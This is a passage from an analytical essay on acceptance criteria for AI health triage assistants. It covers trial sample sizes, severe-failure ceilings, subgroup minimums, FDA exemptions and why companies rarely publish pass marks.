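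Published results for human triage vary so much that the service has to measure its own nurses. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* cites a review in which telephone advice was right in 44% to 98% of cases, with a median of 75%. Results can also differ widely depending on how a study defines success. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish study of a symptom checker with 877 patients. The tool matched the nurse's level of urgency in 53.7% of cases and chose a lower one in 17.2%, yet the study classed 97.6% of the results as safe. None of the four tools reviewed in the 2026 paper used machine learning.

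If the nurses and the assistant both lead 85% of users to the right decision, a test with a 5-point margin, a one-sided error of 2.5% and an 80% chance of passing needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 800

users in each group. At that size, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way, so the assistant passes only if its observed result is less than about 1.5 points below the nurses'. An assistant that is truly 2 points worse would pass about 39% of the time. A margin of 3 points would take about 2,200 users per group.

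The trial counts only if the nurses reach 80%. Otherwise a bad month on the nurse line would lower the standard for the assistant.

### Allowing a few severe failures

A severe failure here is advice to stay at home or wait for a routine appointment when the user's life or long-term health is in immediate danger. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate of severe failures is below a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations without one. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the ceiling, would still not pass this test about 63% of the time, because its chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a severe failure is only (1 − 1/3,000)^3,000 ≈ 37%.

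A larger sample lets the service allow a few failures without raising the ceiling on the failure rate. In every row below, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing.

| Severe failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that the safer assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 53% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% |
| 4 | 9,150 | 81% |

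This works because chance matters less in a larger sample. In 3,000 conversations, the assistant at the ceiling would produce three severe failures on average and the safer one would produce one, so the two are easy to confuse. In 9,150, the averages are about nine and three, and a limit of four failures separates the assistants fairly well. Reading all 9,150 conversations is feasible, since at ten minutes each it would take about 1,500 hours, a little less than one nurse's working year.

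The ceiling of 1 severe failure in 1,000 conversations is less strict than it sounds, because if 3% of users have an emergency, it allows one failure for every 30 emergencies. It is unclear whether nurses would meet it. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* reports clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of calls handled by nurses and 7.3% of those handled by general practitioners, but these figures combine severe and moderate errors. Before it settles on a ceiling, the service should grade a sample of its nurses' calls using the same definition of severe failure.

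### Minimum results for emergencies and subgroups

Emergencies need their own minimum because they barely affect the main endpoint. Of the 800 people who use the assistant in the trial, only about 24 would have an emergency, so the assistant could get all 24 wrong and lose just 3 points of accuracy. Averages hide the same problem in human triage. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a review in which telephone triage was safe for 97% of all patients and 89% of those with urgent problems, but only 46% in high-risk groups.

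If the assistant sends 95% of emergencies to emergency care, the service needs about 240 emergencies to show that the true share is above 90%. The 9,150 conversations should include about 275. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini each sent all five emergency cases to hospital, but five cases are too few to rule out that either one misses 45% of such cases.

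None of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed compared triage accuracy between demographic groups. The illustration requires the lower confidence bound to exceed 75% in each of five groups: people over 65, people with low literacy, people writing in a second language, people with several long-term illnesses, and people whose disability affects how they communicate.

If the assistant's true accuracy is 85%, it has an 80% chance of passing in a group of about 130 people. But it has to pass in all five groups, and the chance of that is only 0.8⁵, or 33%, if the results are independent. With about 220 people per group, the chance of passing rises to 96% in each group and 82% overall. A service that adds minimums without enlarging the groups will therefore reject most good products.

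### Stages, stopping rules and retests

The assistant moves through five stages:

1. Simulated users look for faults. Some cases include a relative who plays down the symptoms, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that such remarks raised the share of shifted recommendations in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%.
2. Actors present pairs of cases that differ in one decisive answer, which the assistant has to ask for. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* used this design at 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, none of which detected the actors. Staff asked on average only 21% of the required questions, and the paired cases showed that a right outcome can hide unsafe questioning.
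3. The service randomly assigns 1,600 callers to the nurse line or the assistant. A nurse watches the assistant's conversations and steps in only to prevent harm. Each intervention counts as a wrong decision.
4. In a supervised service, a nurse reads each of 9,150 conversations before the user receives the advice. Severe failures count even if the nurse stops them.
5. After release, clinicians review a random sample of 400 conversations a month.

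The supervised service stops at the fifth severe failure, because the assistant can no longer pass. It also stops if two severe failures occur in the first 500 conversations. This second rule would stop the safer assistant about 1% of the time, and an assistant that fails once in 100 conversations about 96% of the time. After a stop, the developer must change the system and restart the count with new users. Every attempt goes on a public record, because an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the ceiling has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

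If the service changes its underlying model or extends to another language or to children, the new version must pass every stage again, starting with the simulated users, while the old version stays in service. Full retesting has a precedent in the eye-screening software, whose makers ran a new trial for a change of camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the trial, which tested a version adapted to a cheaper handheld camera on 626 people with diabetes, against non-inferiority endpoints fixed in advance. For a smaller change, such as a reworded instruction, the service repeats the simulations and the tests with actors.

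The monthly sample can also trigger a retest. If fewer than 80% of the 400 users made the right decision, the service returns to full supervision. If true accuracy were 85%, a false alarm would occur in fewer than one month in 200. If accuracy had fallen to 78%, each monthly sample would have about an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

### Is matching the average human enough?

One could argue that the main endpoint is enough on its own, because patients already get advice from fallible people, and rejecting an equally good assistant keeps callers waiting without making anyone safer.

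But the average can be very low. In the Dutch study, staff reached the right outcome in only 58% of the actors' calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. The cases were of moderate or low urgency, and such staff do much better with very urgent ones. An assistant that matched them would still tell two in five of these callers to wait longer than they should. The illustration avoids this by requiring the nurses to reach 80%.

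An assistant's errors also repeat across all its users. If there are 20 equally common kinds of emergency, nurses who miss 5% of each kind at random and an assistant that misses every case of one kind but no others both miss 5% overall. A patient who calls the nurse line twice and reaches different nurses will get the wrong advice both times in only 0.25% of cases, but a patient with the kind of emergency the assistant misses will get the wrong advice every time. ChatGPT Health came close to this pattern, since most of the emergencies it under-triaged came from a single asthma scenario.

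Asking another chatbot may not help, because many products share training data or an underlying model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls the tendency of the same people to get bad results from every system "outcome homogenization". In tests on fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably increased it. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how far training can limit the errors that individually accurate systems make together.

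Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group can make worse decisions when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. They studied employers and lenders who screen applicants, so the proof does not directly apply to patients asking for advice.

Fortune (2026) reports a critic's objection to Doctronic's pilot that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. This is true, but nurses with the same error rate would harm as many people over the same number of calls. The assistant's errors would differ in whom they harm and how soon anyone notices. The illustration should therefore also require the assistant to send at least 80% of cases to emergency care for every type of emergency with at least 20 cases. With 20 cases of a given type, an assistant that catches 95% of that type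 would fail this requirement only about 0.3% of the time.

Matching a nurse may be too strict a requirement when people would otherwise have no help. In the 19 studies reviewed in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), language models chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%.

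Suppose people decide correctly 85% of the time after talking to a nurse, 75% after using the assistant and 60% alone. The assistant then gains 15 points for those who would have decided alone and loses 10 for those who would have called a nurse. If f is the share of users who would have decided alone, the assistant improves decisions overall when

15f > 10(1 − f)

which means that f must exceed 40%. A service with no nurse line at night could reasonably use this lower standard, but it would have to measure f and confirm that users really do better with the assistant. In the Oxford trial, they did not. The ceiling on severe failures should stay in place either way, because bad advice can keep at home someone who would have gone to hospital unaided.

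### Approving a role for an agent that will discuss anything

Another argument is that no such criteria can work, because a general conversational agent will discuss anything. Users will ask it whether to stop taking a blood thinner, for example, and a test of its advice about how urgently to seek care provides little evidence about how it will reply. Approval for one role could then give users false confidence in its other answers.

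This is a good argument against approving ChatGPT itself as a triage service, since its makers offer it for almost any purpose. But the health service would approve a configured product: one version of a model, with its instructions, filters and interface, for one use. The FDA's discussion paper takes the same approach, as Covington notes. A triage nurse can also talk about anything, and the employer expects the nurse to refer questions outside the job. The employer can rely partly on the nurse's training and licence, whereas the service has to test the assistant's behaviour directly.

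The 600 conversations outside the role serve this purpose. Many should begin with an ordinary symptom and then drift to a child's fever, a drug dose or thoughts of suicide. Clinicians decide beforehand whether the assistant should answer, decline or hand over. Needless refusals count as errors, but any dangerous answer fails the assistant. If the conversations are independent and none contains a dangerous answer, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers in such conversations is 0.5%.

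The tests must also vary details that should make no difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of 16 when the message also included normal test results. A tester who used only one version would have concluded either that the banner always appeared in this case or that it never did.

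Acceptance criteria need a separate test for users who deliberately try to break an agent's limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's agent under adversarial use. The office concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. Distinguishing adversarial from typical users is reasonable, but a frightened or confused patient can push an assistant outside its role without meaning to.

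Approving a configured product has a practical limit, because if the assistant declines to discuss the blood thinner, the user can ask ChatGPT on the same phone. The service can reduce this risk by connecting the user to a nurse or pharmacist instead of just refusing, and by asking in follow-up calls where people went for an answer.

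## Why explicit criteria are rarely published

The illustrative criteria for urgency advice fit into a short table, which a health service could publish before testing anything. Companies that offer conversational agents to the public rarely publish anything like it. Some of the usual explanations cover only why no law requires them to, and not why so few do it voluntarily.

### What the public record contains

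Makers of medical devices disclose more, though still not much. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. More than half (53%) gave no sample size, while only 24% gave a sensitivity and 4.5% described the participants' demographics. Only three devices came with data on patient outcomes.

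The low figure for sensitivity is partly explained by the many devices that take measurements or outline organs on a scan, for which sensitivity is the wrong measure. The missing sample sizes are harder to justify, because nobody can calculate a confidence bound without them. Summaries from 2021 onwards reported efficacy more often than earlier ones (36% against 24%) but safety assessments much less often (13% against 37%). In 2024 the FDA authorized 168 AI devices. Fewer than a fifth of their summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity.

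These counts cover results, from which a reader can't tell what a device had to achieve. Lin and colleagues quote a summary for a family of Siemens scanners, according to which all features "met the predetermined acceptance criteria", but the quoted passage does not give the criteria.

Shrestha (2025), in *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria*, used a language model to extract figures from the public FDA summaries of 784 AI software devices. This yielded 2,217 acceptance criteria and 6,396 results, or about one criterion for every three results. The counts are approximate because Shrestha checked only a sample. Some products, especially in radiotherapy, supplied more than 100 criteria each. Still, many device makers have evidently published a threshold. OpenAI's July 2026 system card, by contrast, gives self-harm scores but no pass mark.

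### Claims that keep a product outside the rules

In January 2026 the FDA revised two policies that help determine which health software it examines. Under one of them, *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not intend to check whether a low-risk product that only promotes general health is a device, or whether it meets the requirements for devices. The policy can cover an app that claims to help users manage stress, but not one that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. The FDA warns that coverage under the policy does not mean anyone has shown a product to be safe or effective.

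Two apps could therefore hold much the same conversations with the same users, but only the one marketed as treatment would clearly need evidence. The policy does exclude products that might endanger users without specific controls. A chatbot that talks to suicidal people arguably fits, but the FDA's examples are physical products such as sunlamps, implants and lasers.

The other policy covers software that helps clinicians make decisions. Such software can fall outside the device rules if it meets four criteria, including that the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The new version is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is "clinically appropriate", which it does not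 define. Software that gives recommendations to patients still meets the definition of a device, according to the training provider CITI Program. But the law firm Frier Levitt points out that the guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots.

General assistants stay outside medical device rules mainly because of what their makers say they are for. OpenAI's website describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this statement is not enough, because the FDA may also infer a product's intended use from its design, its distribution and what the company knows about its customers. They add that a lack of safeguards against diagnosis is itself a design choice. The argument from known use is strong, but the one from missing safeguards is too broad,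 since it would also make most search engines medical devices.

The same rule gives companies a reason not to write criteria down. If OpenAI published a minimum accuracy for its advice on how urgently users need care, it could hardly claim that it did not intend people to rely on that advice. A company that announced a target for reducing depression scores with its wellness app would be making a medical claim. It is hard to establish whether companies actually reason this way.

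Disclaimers can also be a poor guide to what a model does. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* describes a study in which Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania and two colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 on simulated clinical cases. They showed the models examples of replies that would keep them outside the device rules, and ran every combination of inputs five times. Both models still gave device-like advice, most often in emergencies. For a probable cardiac arrest, both recommended not only calling emergency services but also giving oxygen, which requires a trained clinician.

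Developers have since replaced both models. The researchers also applied the older guidance, which treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. National Law Review reports that the 2026 version drops most of that language, so some of the same replies might now fall outside the rules. The study still shows that telling a model not to act in a medical role may not stop it from doing so.

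The exemptions cannot fully explain why explicit criteria are rarely published. All 691 devices that Lin and colleagues studied were subject to the rules, yet most of their summaries did not report a sample size.

### Thresholds that makers choose for themselves

Device manufacturers are responsible for choosing their own thresholds, according to Shrestha, a partner at the consultancy Innolitics. A manufacturer that sets a threshold too high may face further rounds of development, and one that sets it too low may face objections from the FDA. Shrestha recommends starting from a rule of thumb, such as 80% for sensitivity and specificity, and then looking for a justification. The strongest justification is a binding requirement for that type of device, followed by the summary of a predicate device, and the weakest is expert opinion.

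If an earlier device's summary gives only results, Shrestha suggests subtracting 10 percentage points and rounding to the nearest 5. A competitor's sensitivity of 89% would become a threshold of 80%. This is a practical way to satisfy a regulator, but the threshold isn't based on an estimate of harm. A company that published it would invite questions about why it chose 80%, and its only reason might be the competitor's score.

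Among the devices in Shrestha's analysis, the median required sensitivity was 80% and the median result was about 90%. The gap could exist even if the thresholds were demanding, because the analysis covers only devices that reached the market, and a sensible developer leaves room for chance, as the planners of the IDx-DR trial did. But Shrestha advises developers to refine their first guess at a threshold as evidence comes in. Doing so is harmless until the final test, after which it defeats the purpose of having a threshold. A reader of the summary can't tell whether the threshold was changed after the test unless the company recorded it publicly beforehand.

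Whether criteria are published also seems to depend on the route to market. Safety assessments were missing from 73% of the 510(k) summaries that Lin and colleagues read and from 45% of the De Novo summaries. There were only 20 De Novo devices, so the comparison is rough, but it fits IDx-DR and the Dexcom G6, which took the De Novo route and came with public thresholds. UpDoc took the 510(k) route, and its summary has explicit pass marks only for later changes. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, reports that 96% of AI devices came through 510(k) and argues that a route based on similarity to older products is incompatible with machine learning. Kim overstates the case by describing 510(k) as a way to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, given how many test results Shrestha found in the summaries. But the route does let a company argue that its product is as good as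 an earlier one without anyone setting a standard for either.

Regulators may know thresholds that the public does not, because an application contains far more than its public summary. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 devices to registered trials. They caution that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight, since the FDA also has monitoring that outsiders cannot see. But hospitals and patients then have to trust a judgement they cannot check. A company could publish its own threshold without revealing its code or training data, so confidentiality is a weak excuse for withholding it.

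Abulibdeh and colleagues put more weight on incentives. They argue that investors value a start-up more for its FDA clearance than for any benefit to patients, and that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not outcome data exist. They do not measure how much each pressure matters. If they are right, a company that publishes a demanding criterion would gain little by meeting it and could fail publicly.

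### Fear of a written harm rate

A company may also worry about how its ceiling on failures would look after a death. If it had adopted the illustration's ceiling of 1 severe failure in 1,000 conversations, a lawyer for the family could tell a jury that the company had planned for such deaths, and a newspaper could put the ceiling in a headline. This motive is plausible but hard to observe, because a company that withholds a number for this reason is unlikely to say so.

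Not publishing a threshold gives a company only limited protection, though. OpenAI has published self-harm test results in which a newer model did worse than an older one. A lawyer might find these results more useful than a threshold, because they show what the company knew. A company that had written down a limit, met it and paused the service whenever failures exceeded it would at least have evidence that it took care.

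The glucose monitor rule also allows some errors, but because its limits are in a federal regulation, manufacturers don't have to defend choosing them. If companies don't publish criteria because they fear lawsuits, they should prefer a number set by a public body to one of their own.

### Secret questions and public pass marks

A model could train on published test questions, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret but a much weaker reason to hide the pass mark. Publishing a requirement that a chatbot catch 90% of emergencies, for example, doesn't help it recognize a stroke.

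A public threshold does make one kind of gaming easier. Suppose the only requirement is to catch 90% of emergencies. In a test with 100 emergencies among 10,000 conversations, a chatbot catches 85 and needlessly sends 5% of the other 9,900 users to hospital. Its developer then makes it more cautious, so that it catches 92 but needlessly sends 15% of the others. The chatbot now passes, though it sends 990 more people to hospital needlessly to catch seven more emergencies.

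A second threshold, limiting needless referrals, would stop developers from meeting the 90% threshold just by making an agent more cautious. Hiding the figure would not prevent this, because any developer could guess that more caution helps. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly wants the FDA's risk criteria to account for the harm from both too much and too little escalation.

A tester who keeps the questions secret can still publish who wrote them, how many there are, how often the graders agreed, and which emergencies, languages and age groups the questions cover. Readers need these details to interpret a pass mark. ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate, for example, depends heavily on which emergencies the test includes.

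Some settings inside a product need to stay secret. If a service disclosed that it alerts parents after a third explicit message about self-harm, a teenager could stop after two. The acceptance criterion is separate from this setting. It might require that alerts reach parents in 90% of serious cases, and knowing that would not help the teenager avoid detection.

If a company keeps its threshold secret, outsiders also cannot know whether it moved the threshold after seeing the results. A company that wants to keep its plans from competitors could deposit its criteria with an outside body before the test and publish them with the results.

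### Models that change and experts who disagree

Evidence about a model goes out of date quickly. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and one for GPT-6 Astra in September, so by the time a trial that began in July had followed users for six months, the model it tested would no longer be the company's newest. But the same threshold, such as a ceiling of 1 severe failure in 1,000 conversations, can apply to any model, and UpDoc's change plan contains pass marks for versions that do not exist yet. OpenAI already sets numerical thresholds in its biology tests.

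Rapid change is a reason to design tests that a developer can repeat cheaply. Device makers have been slow to plan for such change. Only 16.7% of the AI devices authorized in 2024 reported a predetermined change control plan, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* suggests that manufacturers are still unsure how to implement these plans.

A related argument is that the agents are too open-ended to test in the usual way. Eglovitch reports the FDA's view that generative devices may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs for developers to test a representative sample. This limits how much a test can prove, but a service can still set a maximum failure rate for a random sample of its real conversations. Kim accuses the FDA of treating the difficulty of evaluating AI as a reason to move from preventing harm to correcting it afterwards.

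Disagreement among experts is a more serious obstacle, because better tests would not remove it. Suppose that for every 1,000 users, a symptom chatbot gets 40 people to care sooner and wrongly reassures four. One doctor considers a wrong reassurance five times as bad as earlier care is good, so the benefit (40) outweighs the harm (4 × 5 = 20). Another considers it 20 times as bad, so the harm comes to 80 and the chatbot should stay off the market. The doctors agree on the data but reach different verdicts, because harm equals benefit at a weight of 10 and their weights fall on either side of it.

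Public comments on AI for mental health were similarly divided. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory read all 116 comments that the FDA received by the deadline in a consultation linked to its advisers' November 2025 meeting. The firm's *Paranoid Android* reports that clinicians generally opposed using AI in place of licensed professionals, while some developers wanted lighter regulation of wellness tools. Some commenters thought AI tools could improve access in underserved areas, given adequate safeguards.

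At an earlier meeting of the same committee, in 2024, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo argued that local governance of AI is probably more important than national governance "because value sets are often local", according to RAPS. For example, a rural county without a night clinic might reasonably accept a chatbot that a city with several hospitals would reject. Such differences are an argument for publishing several thresholds, each with its reasons, because residents can't dispute a weighting they haven't been told about.

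Disagreement also hasn't stopped regulators from setting numerical criteria for other products. Specialists can disagree about how to grade a retina and which glucose errors are dangerous, yet IDx-DR and the Dexcom G6 both had to meet fixed limits.

### Nobody has the job

The FDA regulates products by their intended use, but one general assistant may act as a doctor, a counsellor and a tutor, and no single agency covers all three roles. Even within medicine, the FDA's role is uncertain. At the 2024 meeting, advisers debated whether the agency, the manufacturers or the health systems should be accountable for generative devices, and some asked whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts now question the agency's authority over devices that can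 do a doctor's work. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA still plans to develop a policy.

Legislation has not supplied explicit criteria. Martin and Peile count more than 200 state laws on AI, but these mostly concern transparency, consumer protection and child safety. In December 2025 a presidential order authorized the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

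Weissman suggests a new type of authorization for general decision support that would not tie a product to one medical use. This would suit general assistants much better than the current routes. But Weissman concedes that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of activity, so the new route would initially lack the same numbers. Kim would go further and have the FDA's drug centre, or a new centre, regulate medical AI.

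No numerical threshold applies to every general assistant because there is no mandate for one, but a smaller body can still set one for its own purposes. Weissman expects states and hospitals to have growing opportunities to fill the gaps in oversight, and Utah has since set minimum rates of agreement with physicians for two of its pilots. A hospital or school district could do the same in a purchasing contract, with a right to cancel if the product falls short.

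### The case against early numbers

Setting a threshold too early can entrench a bad measure. If a regulator in 2024 had required health chatbots to pass medical licensing exams, the three models in the Oxford trial would mostly have passed, although they did not measurably help people choose the right level of care. Developers would then have spent their effort on exam questions.

Device regulation shows how such a number could last. Under Shrestha's method, a company justifies its threshold by citing the one in an earlier company's summary. A threshold that began as a guess can become a precedent for a whole category of products, even if nobody checks whether it protects patients.

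Fixed numerical requirements can also keep useful products from people who need them. A small charity may be unable to pay for 9,150 supervised conversations, and a service in a minority language may never have enough users to reach that number. The Chamber warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. It also objects to abrupt cutoffs that place very different regulatory burdens on similar products. A 90% threshold, for example, would exclude a chatbot that catches 89% of emergencies, even though it is hardly more dangerous than one that catches 91%.

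These objections are good reasons to make early thresholds provisional. A regulator could publish a threshold with the reasons for it, the date of the next review and the evidence that would change it. Public bodies already revise their rules this way. The FDA's 2026 wellness policy replaced one from 2019, and Utah tightened its rule for prescription renewals during the pilot.

The regulator can also soften the boundary by attaching different conditions to different results. For example, a chatbot could not be used if its lower confidence bound for catching emergencies were below 80%. Between 80% and 90%, it could operate if a nurse read every reply before the user did, and above 90% the nurse could check only a sample. The charity with few users could then start under supervision and collect its evidence while the chatbot is in use.

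Companies that fail a provisional threshold will press for a lower one. Any revision should therefore apply only to tests that have not yet begun, and the old threshold should remain on record beside the new one. Anyone could then see and question a change such as a regulator lowering the requirement from 90% to 85% a month after a large company scored 87%.
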